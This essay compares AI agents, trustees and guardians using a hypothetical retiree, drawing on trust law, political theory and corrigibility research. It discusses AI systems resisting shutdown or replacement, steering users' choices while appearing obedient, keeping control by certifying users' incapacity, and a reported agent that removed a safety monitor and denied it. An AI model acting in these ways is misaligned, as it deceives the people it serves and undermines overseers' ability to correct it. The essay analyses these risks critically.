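Cholbi offers a way to compare such interferences. Making a choice takes the powers to recognise an option as worth considering, to choose among options and to carry out the choice. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. If he has already decided not to drink, she might hide a friend's invitation to a bar. She might instead exaggerate the dangers of alcohol to change his mind, or try to keep him from ever learning that people enjoy drinking.

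Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the mildest of these because it serves a goal the son has already chosen. Exaggerating the dangers is worse because it changes his goal and therefore everything he does to pursue it. By the same reasoning, keeping him from ever thinking of the option would be worse still.

If Dana wants a secure retirement, an AI that refuses to sell her shares interferes only with her means of achieving it. An AI that never mentions annuities, which would guarantee her an income for life, removes an option without her noticing. Yet the refusal is far more likely to end up in court, because Dana knows about it and can complain, whereas a person whose preferences the AI has shaped will probably be content.

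The agency model has this problem too. An AI agent can obey every order Dana gives and still control her by influencing what she orders. Its records would show perfect obedience. Dana might have more control over her life with a trustee that openly refuses her once a year than with an agent that persuades her every time instead of refusing.

An AI can't avoid influencing Dana to some extent, because it has to describe her options somehow. Dworkin points out that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The AI could tell Dana that it is steering her, but this may not protect her much. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after they learned that someone had chosen it for its effect. Showing her both wordings, or letting a rival AI describe the same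 options, would probably help more.

### Expertise and the right to decide

Political theorists use "guardianship" to mean rule by the people who know best, an idea that goes back to Plato. Robert Dahl attacked it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he thought American nuclear policy treated citizens as children who lacked the expertise to take part, and so turned them into wards of the state.

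Dahl held that guardians would need to know how to achieve the public good, to understand morally what it is, and to have the "virtue", or will, to pursue it. An AI that invests better than any human has shown only the first of these. Its forecasts can't settle whether Dana should retire early or leave more to her daughter. Virtue is much the same as the loyalty that she had no good way to measure when she was deciding whether to delegate.

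*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that Dahl's case rests partly on human limits, since he thought no actual group had the knowledge and virtue to rule. A superhuman AI might have the knowledge. But Dahl had other arguments, which *The democracy and substantive justice* (Shaveko, 2024) summarises and disputes. One is that an elite may know what is right and still not do it unless the people control it. Another is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

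Shaveko replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. That is surely true, but we would still need a way to find those people and keep them honest, so Dahl's arguments about control and selection still apply to an AI that knows everything. In *On Political Equality*, Dahl also accepts that the best judge of a person's interests varies with the situation. Dana is the best judge of whether she would mind working for another three years, even if the AI is the best judge of what her bonds will earn.

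David Estlund's objection would apply even to an AI with all the qualities Dahl asked for. Estlund argues that it is a fallacy to move from "expert" to "boss". Viehoff (2016) quotes him in *Authority and Expertise* as saying that even if you know better, "it certainly does not follow in any obvious way that you may rule". A doctor may know that a patient ought to exercise, but that doesn't give her the right to force him to go to a gym.

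Courts sometimes make the same distinction. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence.

Estlund explains the gap by requiring that political justifications be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Claims to expertise seldom meet that requirement. Viehoff reports that critics find it hard to say which points of view count as reasonable, and proposes a different explanation. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for a person's unreliability, but it can't if she is no better at identifying the expert than at making the original decision. If Dana is as bad at choosing a loyal AI as she is at choosing bonds, obeying the AI she chooses won't solve her problem. This objection is much weaker if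 independent testers can tell her which AI is reliable.

Viehoff also distinguishes between expertise as the reason people must obey someone and expertise as only a reason to appoint her to an office whose authority comes from elsewhere. A trustee's authority comes from the trust document, and skill is only a good reason to choose that trustee. If Dana appointed the second-best AI by mistake, it would still be her trustee, and the best AI would have no power over her. But if an AI's authority came from knowing better, that authority would grow with every improvement in its abilities, whatever Dana had agreed to.

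### The kind master

Philip Pettit's objection, as Rost explains it, is that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still a slave. If an AI guardian approves every holiday Dana asks for, she still needs its permission to travel. She may also start asking only for holidays she expects it to approve.

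On Pettit's view, power need not dominate people if they can effectively contest and control it. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, for example. A trustee bound by clear terms could meet this condition if Dana could take it to court and the court could remove it. Rost doubts that such control would work for a superhuman AI. Institutional reform can fix a badly designed institution, but it can do little about domination that comes from the gap in ability.

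One reply is that unused power is common. Dana's neighbour may be strong enough to rob her, but that doesn't make her his slave. Pettit's defenders can answer that the law restrains the neighbour, and that the worry about a superhuman AI is that the law might not restrain it.

But the objection then applies to obedient AI too. An AI agent that has followed all of Dana's orders may still be able to deceive her or resist shutdown, and she depends on its disposition not to. Pettit's argument therefore gives her little reason to prefer an agent to a trustee, but good reason to limit what either can do, for example by having a bank hold her shares and refuse the AI's withdrawals.

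### Authority without understanding or consent

Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that people should sometimes obey an authority they can't second-guess. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Dana has reasons to protect her retirement income, so if she would do that more reliably by accepting the AI's decisions than by making her own, the AI has some authority over her investments. Viehoff adds that the AI would also have this authority if accepting its decisions let her do equally well with less time and effort.

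Dana doesn't have to understand the AI's reasoning for Raz's argument to apply, just as a patient can sensibly take the dose her pharmacist recommends without knowing the reasons for it. But the argument covers only matters on which the AI really is more reliable, and Raz accepted that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to get right. So the AI might have authority over Dana's bonds but not over whether she remarries.

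However, Dana does need some way to assess the AI's record. Rost thinks this gets harder as the gap in ability grows. A very capable AI may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. If it trades for millions of people, its trades move the prices Dana would judge it by. It may also anticipate and influence the measures people use to evaluate it, and perhaps only a system of similar ability would notice that a measure had stopped tracking what people value.

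In Rost's summary, Evan Fox-Decent defends authority without consent by arguing that a state's authority comes from its fiduciary relationship with its people. Children don't choose their parents and most citizens don't choose their state, but both parents and states can hold power legitimately if they use it for the people subject to it. So Dana's inability to give fully informed consent to an AI she doesn't understand doesn't necessarily make its authority illegitimate.

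Fox-Decent's argument fits people like Walter better than it fits Dana. Walter's dementia is too advanced for him to choose, so he needs somebody to manage his money, and a court could appoint an AI and later replace it. Dana can choose for herself, so an AI can ask her before taking power over her savings. The argument also requires that the fiduciary serve people's interests and that they be able to take the power back. Rost concludes that fiduciary theory is the theory most open to AI authority and also the one most undermined by a large gap in ability between the AI and the beneficiary, who has to be able to tell whether the AI is serving her.

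### Six tests for a superhuman authority

Rost combines many of these objections in a framework for judging any AI that governs people. The framework is about public institutions, but most of it also applies to a private trustee. Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution. A constitution limits it to a few tasks, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job, so the failures in the table would occur even with a loyal AI.

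| Test | Question | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it answer for its decisions and face consequences? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
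| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can other institutions cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A failure is structural if it would persist however engineers built the AI. Several AIs that check one another might solve the problem of resilience. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to solve because, in Rost's view, nobody yet has a theory of what it means to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasons, or to contest a power that permanently outmatches them.

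Rost's most important claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop working as separate safeguards when the agent is a superhuman AI. All three depend on people's ability to evaluate what the AI does, so if people lose that ability, all three fail together. With a central bank, one safeguard can make up for a weakness in another. The bank may explain itself badly, but a legislature can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her.

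This argument is convincing for safeguards that require people to judge the AI's reasoning, but less so for simpler ones, such as checking for undisclosed commissions. Rost also distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to read, from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with perfect tools. If the reasoning behind the AI's forecasts for Dana is only opaque, better tools could restore much of the oversight.

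Rost considers the objection that an AI that people can't understand was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That shows the tests aren't rigged against every institution. But Rost's test of legitimacy treats being understood as part of legitimacy, so someone who cares only about results will not accept it.

The test of subsidiarity also explains how a trustee could gradually become a guardian. Rost describes three ways a limited authority expands. People may give it more work because it has done well, it may exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or the boundaries of its mandate may be unclear. After five good years, Dana might also give the AI her pension and household bills to manage. During a crash, it might freeze her current account, and she might later thank it. If she wanted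 to lend her brother money, it might classify the loan as an investment and refuse. She would have accepted almost every step, but the AI would then control about as much as a conservator does. To prevent this, Rost suggests limits that are hard to change, crisis plans made in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundaries.

### When AI helps to write the law

Those protections depend on people being able to use the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI systems to draft, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it. This has begun on a small scale. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to help research and write opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour.

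Kolt points out that an AI with influence over the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient. But AI-written law could harm people even if no AI was trying to benefit itself. The rules might change faster than people could learn them, or rest on reasoning that nobody could follow. They might also require precautions against more risks than any human could track. If a court required every trustee to invest as carefully as the best AI, no human could safely take the job, and Dana would have no human alternative to her AI trustee.

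Kolt calls the danger "legal disempowerment" and borrows a description of it from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who warn that a legal system could become so alien that people could no longer take part in it as autonomous agents. This is a forecast, since human officials have remained responsible for the laws and judgments in the examples so far. Kolt also cites work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, but that work does not cover the legal system.

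Some scholars would give AI systems legal rights, partly so that they and humans can make mutually beneficial deals. Kolt warns that this could backfire, just as legal recognition of corporations helped create powerful bodies that influence the law for their own ends. An AI trustee with legal rights could be easier to sue, but it could also go to court to defend its position against Dana.

### An AI that is always right and one that allows mistakes

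Suppose Dana's AI never explains its decisions, but they all turn out well. She can verify part of this by checking its predictions. If it makes 40 that she can check and all of them come true, she can be fairly sure that it is very reliable, because an AI that was right only 90% of the time would have about a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 right. On Raz's view, she would then have good reason to follow it in similar matters.

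Trust law usually lets trustees keep their reasons for discretionary decisions to themselves, so the AI's silence alone does not make it a guardian. But its 40 successes were about prices, and they are little evidence that it can identify what she wants from her life. If it moved from choosing her bonds to choosing her retirement date, she would have no explanation to alert her to the change. She would also learn nothing that might help her if it later began to make mistakes.

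Estlund's point also applies here. Dana could take the AI's advice, so the power to overrule her matters only when she has heard the advice and still disagrees. If making her own decisions is part of what is good for her, as Mill thought, overruling her does some harm even when the AI is right about the money. An AI that was right about everything would take this into account and overrule her less often than one that was right only about investments.

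Now imagine a different AI that acts as Dana's agent. She wants to lend her brother $60,000 to open a restaurant. The AI tells her she has an 85% chance of losing all of it. She lends it anyway, and the restaurant fails. She has lost 15% of her savings three years before she planned to retire.

Whether the AI should have stopped her depends partly on why she did it. If she believed her brother had already signed a lease and he hadn't, she was like the man at the bridge, and the AI should have corrected her before sending the money. If she knew the odds and wanted to give him a chance, the loan may not have been a mistake, since the AI's estimate covers only the money, not what helping him was worth to her. If she only wanted to make a profit, a weak paternalist would have a case for refusing.

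An AI that kept quiet about the 85% so that she would learn from her loss would also fail to respect her choice. Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism, even when she then does exactly what she had planned.

For a competent adult, the AI that warns her and then obeys is usually the better choice, as long as she can recover from the loss. She could recover from losing $60,000, perhaps by working a little longer, but probably not from losing all $400,000. That is a reason to limit how much she can lose at once, but not to give the AI a general power to overrule her. A limit can prevent the worst mistakes without the AI having to judge each of her reasons.

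### Whether a ward can lose the ability to leave

Mill thought that people exercise their powers of observation, judgment and self-control only to the extent that they run their own lives. If those powers weaken without use, guardianship could create the incapacity that justifies it. In the earlier falling-market example, a loyal AI did better to overrule Dana once her chance of choosing wrongly exceeded 20%. Suppose that chance is 15% now and rises by one percentage point for each year the AI makes her decisions. After six years it would be 21%, and the AI would stop deferring to her. The AI would be right about her abilities, but its own help would have caused them to decline.

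That is only a possibility, and there is little evidence on whether it happens to wards. Guardians' annual reports to the courts often contain too little detail to show it. Comparing wards with other people wouldn't settle the question either, because many wards have dementia and would decline under any arrangement.

Evidence from related settings is suggestive at best. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers became less likely to fix an AI agent's errors after it had done a task correctly, but this doesn't show that they lost the ability to fix them. Mitchell and colleagues' argument that unused skills fade is about people at work, and wards may differ. The adults in the Massachusetts pilot of supported decision-making became more confident, but they may not have become more competent.

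Losing a skill matters only if the person will need it again. Dana could forget how to choose bonds and be no worse off, as long as she could still replace the AI with another adviser. To do that, she would have to notice that something was wrong, know that she was allowed to leave, and find someone to help her.

Britney Spears worked at a very high level throughout her conservatorship, so a loss of professional skill doesn't explain why it lasted so long. It lasted partly because she didn't know she could ask to end it and couldn't choose her own lawyer. An AI that controlled what Dana heard could keep her as a ward in the same way, even if her judgment was as good as ever. She would be much safer if a court or a bank sent the yearly notice of her right to leave and included the name of a lawyer the AI had not chosen.

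## Arrangements that combine delegation with a power to take control back

Lawyers have several ways to delegate a decision while keeping the power to take it back, or to transfer control to someone else when a particular event happens. These give Dana options between an AI that obeys every order and one that she can never overrule. These arrangements differ in who makes the final decision and who determines whether the event has happened.

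### Revocable trusts, durable powers and directed trusts

Suppose Dana makes the AI trustee of her $400,000 but keeps the power to revoke the trust. Under section 603 of the *Uniform Trust Code*, the trustee of a revocable trust owes its duties only to the settlor, in this case Dana, and the other beneficiaries' rights are subject to her control. So her daughter, as a beneficiary, couldn't object if Dana withdrew half the money to buy a boat. The AI can trade without waiting for orders, but if it refuses to sell in a falling market, Dana can revoke the trust, take back the shares and sell them herself.

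Dana has final control over the trust until she dies or, in many states, until she loses capacity. The model statute lets each state decide whether to include the condition about capacity. After that point, the trustee also owes duties to her daughter. A conservator can still revoke the trust on Dana's behalf, but only with a court's approval.

Anyone who can influence Dana can abuse her power to revoke. A caller pretending to be from her bank could persuade her to end the trust and send him the money, and the trustee would have no right to stop her. Revoking may also fail if the trustee won't cooperate. If the AI controls the only login to the account, Dana can cancel its authority and still not get her shares before the market closes, which is another reason for an independent bank to hold them.

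Dana could instead keep the AI as her agent under a durable power of attorney, which continues after she loses capacity. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), another American model statute, makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. Once Dana loses capacity, the agent must do what it knows she would reasonably expect, and otherwise act in her best interest. In practice, the agent then makes the final decisions, so the agency becomes close to a guardianship set up without a hearing.

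Relatives can ask a court to review the agent's conduct. If Dana objects, the court must dismiss their request unless it finds that she can no longer revoke the power. This rule protects Dana from meddling relatives while she is capable, but it also gives a dishonest agent a reason to get her to sign an objection.

A power of attorney usually takes effect when the principal signs it, so nobody has to announce that she has lost capacity. If her agent were an AI, the loss could easily go unnoticed, because the AI would keep making the same kinds of trades and sending her the same monthly reports after she had stopped understanding them.

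In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee gives the trustee binding instructions on certain matters. The *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) calls this person a trust director and generally holds her to the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. The trustee must follow the director's instructions unless doing so would be wilful misconduct.

Dana could name her accountant as director, with power to order the AI out of any investment. The accountant wouldn't need to forecast the bond market to see that Dana had too much money in it. But if the AI's provider gets one of its own employees named as director instead, the person overseeing the AI will have the same conflict of interest as the provider. Dana could also make the AI the director and a bank the trustee. The AI would then decide what to buy, and the bank would hold the shares and carry out the AI's orders. However,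 a bank that is liable only for wilful misconduct has little reason to question an order that is merely foolish.

### Beneficiaries who want the money early

A beneficiary may also want to end a trust that somebody else set up. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man left East India Company stock in trust for Daniel Vautier. The trustees were to accumulate the dividends until Vautier was 25 and then give him everything. At 21, then the age of majority in England, he asked for the stock, and the court let him have it. Nobody else had any interest in the property, so the trustees had nobody else to protect it for.

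English law also lets several beneficiaries end a trust, even against the settlor's written wishes, if they all have capacity, all agree, and are together entitled to the whole of it. The danger is that a creditor or fraudster may target a beneficiary as soon as they are old enough to claim the property.

American courts took the opposite approach in *Claflin v Claflin* (1889). Wilbur Claflin's will gave his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the remainder before he turned 25. Massachusetts's highest court refused, although the money could never go to anyone else. It held that his father was entitled to choose the dates, and thought Adelbert was less likely to waste the money while the trustees held it.

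The *Uniform Trust Code* keeps a version of this rule. If the settlor is dead, the beneficiaries can end an irrevocable trust early only if a court finds that continuing it is not necessary to achieve any material purpose. The settlor's terms therefore take priority over the beneficiaries' wishes, and a trustee that wants to keep earning fees has a reason to argue that every term serves a material purpose.

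The case for the American rule is that Wilbur Claflin was giving away his own money and could have given Adelbert nothing. That argument doesn't apply to an AI company that writes a lock into its terms of service, because the savings belong to Dana. She might sensibly lock up some of her money until she is 70, but that should be her choice.

Engineers could build a version of each of these arrangements:

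| Legal device | AI design | What moves control |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable trust | The AI decides alone, but the user can cancel its authority and take everything back | The user's order, death or loss of capacity |
| Durable power of attorney | The AI follows orders, then works from the user's known wishes if she can no longer give any | Loss of capacity |
| Directed trust | The AI decides, but a named person can give it binding orders | That person's order |
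| Trust under *Saunders v Vautier* | The AI holds property until a competent adult asks for it | Adulthood and a request |
| Trust under *Claflin v Claflin* | The AI holds property until a date that the user can't bring forward | The date |

### Who certifies the event

Some of the events in the table are easy to confirm. A birth certificate proves that Vautier is 21, and a death certificate proves that a settlor has died. Loss of capacity is much harder to establish, and control over everything may depend on it.

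Dana could sign a springing power of attorney, which would take effect only when she loses capacity. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, she can name the person who will certify her incapacity. If she names nobody, a doctor or, in some states, a psychologist can certify it in writing. California lets her name the agent, so the person who gains the power can also certify that it has begun.

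A medical certificate can decide who controls a trust's property, as it did in the dispute over the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team. Donald and Shelly Sterling held the team through a family trust whose terms removed a trustee if two doctors certified that he was incapacitated. In 2014, after the league banned Donald Sterling for racist remarks, his wife arranged for two doctors to examine him, and both certified that he could not act. She became sole trustee and agreed to sell the team for $2 billion. He disputed the finding. He still had the power to revoke the trust and take the property back, but he used it only after she had made the deal, and the California courts let the sale go through.

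If the AI certifies whether Dana has capacity, she can in practice revoke the trust only as long as the AI finds that she has it. The AI then decides whether she can take control back, under both the revocable trust and the durable power, whatever the documents provide. As with Buchanan and Brock's rule on risky choices, she would be most likely to lose her right to decide when she seriously disagreed with the AI. An honest but overconfident AI could take control this way without wanting power.

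Frequent checking makes this worse. Suppose the AI assesses Dana's capacity every month from her messages and spending, and each assessment has a 1% chance of wrongly finding that she has lost it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. If a doctor must examine her before anything changes, and doctors wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, the ten-year risk falls to about 6%. It would be higher if the doctor relied on worrying incidents that the AI had selected.

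An AI could also have the opposite bias, toward not reporting a client's incapacity. Under a durable power of attorney that is already in force, a provider that earns commissions would profit from a client with undiagnosed dementia who approves every purchase. Its AI might never mention symptoms such as her asking the same question four times a day.

The AI will probably be among the first to see such signs, so stopping it from reporting them would be wasteful. It would be safer to let it report them to someone Dana chose while she was well, and to leave the decision to doctors whom the provider doesn't pay. Dana could also make sure the AI gains nothing from the certificate by having her daughter take over the right to give orders when Dana loses capacity. The AI would then remain an agent and obey her daughter instead. This removes much of the danger of letting the AI report the signs,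 though it depends on the daughter.

Dana should also be able to get control back more easily than she can lose it, for example with one doctor's letter instead of two. Making it easier to regain control would also help a fraudster who had won her confidence, so a short delay before large withdrawals would still be useful.

### Holding resources until people can give instructions

A few AI researchers have considered something like a trust for humanity. Their discussion started from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might follow: a person's instructions, what she meant by them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. An agent follows the person's instructions and what she meant by them. A guardian using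 substituted judgment tries to follow something like her informed preferences, and a trustee serves her interests within the terms of the trust.

One response to Gabriel was that an AI need not work out what people ultimately want. It could be like a parent who keeps a child safe in a sandpit and lets the child decide what to build. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sympathised with this but pointed out that other people will meanwhile be building factories and armies, so the child will inherit nothing unless the parent competes on the child's behalf. Without strong agreements to limit that competition, the AI would have to acquire resources and hand them over once people were mature enough to give it direct instructions. Christiano suspected that this would not be much harder for an AI than acquiring resources for itself, so the main problem would be building one that would try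 to help.

This arrangement is close to a trust for a minor. Its great advantage is that the trustee needs to know only a little about the beneficiary's interests, since more resources will make almost anything people might later want easier to achieve. The AI could start before anyone had settled what a good future would look like.

Children grow up on a fairly reliable schedule, but humanity has no such schedule for becoming wise. If the AI has to certify that people are wise enough, it can keep control until it is satisfied, which may never happen. In *Saunders v Vautier*, the court let Vautier take his inheritance at 21 without asking whether he was wise. People could choose a similarly crude trigger for an AI to return control, such as a fixed date or a vote. They might then get control before they were ready, but they wouldn't need the AI's approval.

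Christiano also accepted that an AI would have to decide which child gets the resources. Parents with several children can settle this in a will, but humanity has no agreed settlor and its members are already competing. An AI that chose among them would be making the kind of political decision that the trust was supposed to postpone.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because an AI that competed successfully for 30 years might control more resources than any court that could order it to hand them over. Instalments like Wilbur Claflin's could be a partial remedy. If the AI had to hand over a tenth of its holdings after the first two years, people would learn whether it complied while they could still act on a refusal. A disloyal AI might make the early transfers to win trust, so they would be evidence of loyalty but not proof. They would also leave people with resources of their own.

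### An AI whose only goal is to be correctable

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training an AI whose one overriding goal is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control it. If Dana were its principal, the AI would look after her savings because she had told it to, not because it wanted her to have a comfortable retirement.

Potham and Harms argue that a capable AI with other goals has a reason to keep running and to protect those goals from change, because otherwise it can't achieve them. Even an AI trustee devoted to Dana's retirement would have a reason to resist replacement by a system that it expected to invest worse, whereas an AI that cared only about being correctable would not. They also think that corrigibility might reinforce itself, since an AI with this goal would want to get better at helping its principal correct it.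 A trustee with a slightly mistaken idea of Dana's interests has no comparable reason to fix the mistake. This is still a hypothesis. The paper proposes experiments on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters but reports no results.

The trust model assumes that Dana can't monitor the AI. Under Harms's proposal, the AI would work on that problem by making its reasoning, doubts and flaws understandable to her and by asking before it did anything irreversible. In one of the paper's examples, an AI learns English so that its principal can correct it in words. In another, an AI finds a refrigerator open and closes it because food spoilage is irreversible. It then tells its principal, who may have had a reason for leaving the door open.

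For Dana, this could be rather like having a good supporter under supported decision-making. The AI might choose a portfolio she could understand over a slightly better one she couldn't, and teach her enough about bonds to ask useful questions. But if its forecast rests on thousands of small patterns, she won't be able to check it, however much the AI teaches her. If the AI asks her whether to go ahead, it will learn what she wants but not whether the forecast is right. She would keep control, but give up some of the returns that a trustee with full discretion could have earned.

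The standard objection is that an obedient AI will serve a bad principal as faithfully as a good one. Potham and Harms accept much of this. In one of their training examples, a principal orders an AI to produce a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. An AI that refuses and offers accurate history instead counts as a failure, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An AI also fails if it is told to throw away all the food in a pantry but gives the usable cans to a food bank.

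The proposal relies mainly on safeguards outside the AI to deal with bad principals. Certification programmes would test a principal's competence and ethics, principals would be liable for what the AI did under their guidance, and technical limits would block some harmful acts no matter who ordered them. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back some of what the proposal was meant to avoid. Whoever certifies principals decides who may command a very powerful system. Limits that no principal can change are fixed terms, as in a trust, and if they were part of the AI's own goals, corrigibility would no longer be its only goal. Separate software could enforce the limits instead, but it would have to withstand a principal who could use a very capable AI against it.

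It also matters a lot who the principal is. In one test that Potham and Harms propose, the principal tells the AI to be helpful, harmless and honest with outsiders, and later gives a conflicting order. The AI should follow the later order. If the principal is Dana's provider, Dana is an outsider, and the AI would be honest with her only until the provider told it to stop.

A trustee can do better here, because it may refuse orders that the terms of the trust don't allow, and courts won't enforce a trust for an unlawful purpose. But neither rule protects against a settlor whose terms are cruel but lawful. A corrigible AI stops serving a cruel principal when he dies or somebody removes him, whereas a trustee may have to keep carrying out a cruel settlor's wishes afterwards.

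Some people would prefer an AI that accepts correction only when its designers would have approved. Such an AI would have to judge for itself which principals were legitimate, and if that judgment were faulty, it would refuse the corrections that could repair it. A more cautious design would let the AI refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but never let it resist when people try to stop or change it. A bad principal could still make this AI obey him, but he would have to retrain it first, and other people in his organisation might notice.

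### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave. Neither company uses the terms of fiduciary law, but both documents combine several of its categories. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for the models it offers for general use, and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec in October 2026.

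Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new version appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

The Model Spec's basic structure is agency with several ranked principals. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. If Dana used an investment app built on GPT, she would rank third, so her order to sell would count unless the developer or OpenAI had ruled it out. OpenAI also wants GPT to understand what people mean instead of following their words literally, which agency law already expects of a human agent.

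Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Above them are root-level rules, which neither group can change. To Dana, these look like the terms of a trust because they bind the AI whatever she orders. However, OpenAI can rewrite them, so it resembles the settlor of a revocable trust. In October, it moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he cites an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference.

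The Spec's position on paternalism is firmly against guardianship. OpenAI warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help her think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a choice she has already made. This rules out substituted judgment for anyone who can still decide. Dana would get a warning and perhaps a suggestion to wait until morning, but her sale would then go ahead. The passage fits Walter less well, because his dementia prevents the reflection that GPT would be trying to support.

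OpenAI also declines to make its models trustees for humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. The company's goals also include keeping its licence to operate. A company may reasonably want that, but a trustee could not weigh its own interests against a beneficiary's without authorisation.

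The October version adds a section on human oversight that is close to what Harms wants, though as one requirement among many. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In these respects the model is an agent.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is harder to classify as agency or trusteeship. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude should be helpful while remaining safe, ethical and compliant with the company's guidelines, so an instruction alone doesn't settle what Claude should do. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A trustee may refuse an order because the trust document gives the decision to the trustee. If Claude refuses because a task is wrong, it is acting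 as neither an agent nor a trustee, and is more like a doctor who won't perform a particular operation.

In a passage of the constitution quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it refuses. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, as a trustee often may, but it must make clear when it isn't helping or is helping only in part. It also must not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. An agent's duty to keep its principal informed would require much the same.

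Conscientious objection leaves Dana much freer than trusteeship does. She can't sell if a trustee refuses to, but if Claude refuses, she can still log in and make the sale herself or ask another AI. This difference disappears if Claude has the only practical access to her account, which depends on how somebody set up the software, not on the constitution.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also contains a protection that resembles a trustee's minimum duties. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. An operator could limit Claude to discussing the operator's own funds, but could not have it deceive Dana about them in a way that harmed her. Dana doesn't have to negotiate for this protection, and the operator can't waive it on her behalf.

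The January text returns to the agency model for correction. Claude may disagree with Anthropic and decline to take part in something, but it may not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or resist shutdown or retraining. This is close to the cautious design that allows refusal but not resistance. However, it chiefly protects Anthropic as the principal, and OpenAI likewise keeps the power to rewrite the rules at the top of its chain of command. Either company could therefore change, without asking Dana, the terms on which an AI looks after her money. In an ordinary revocable trust, the person who put in the money holds that power.
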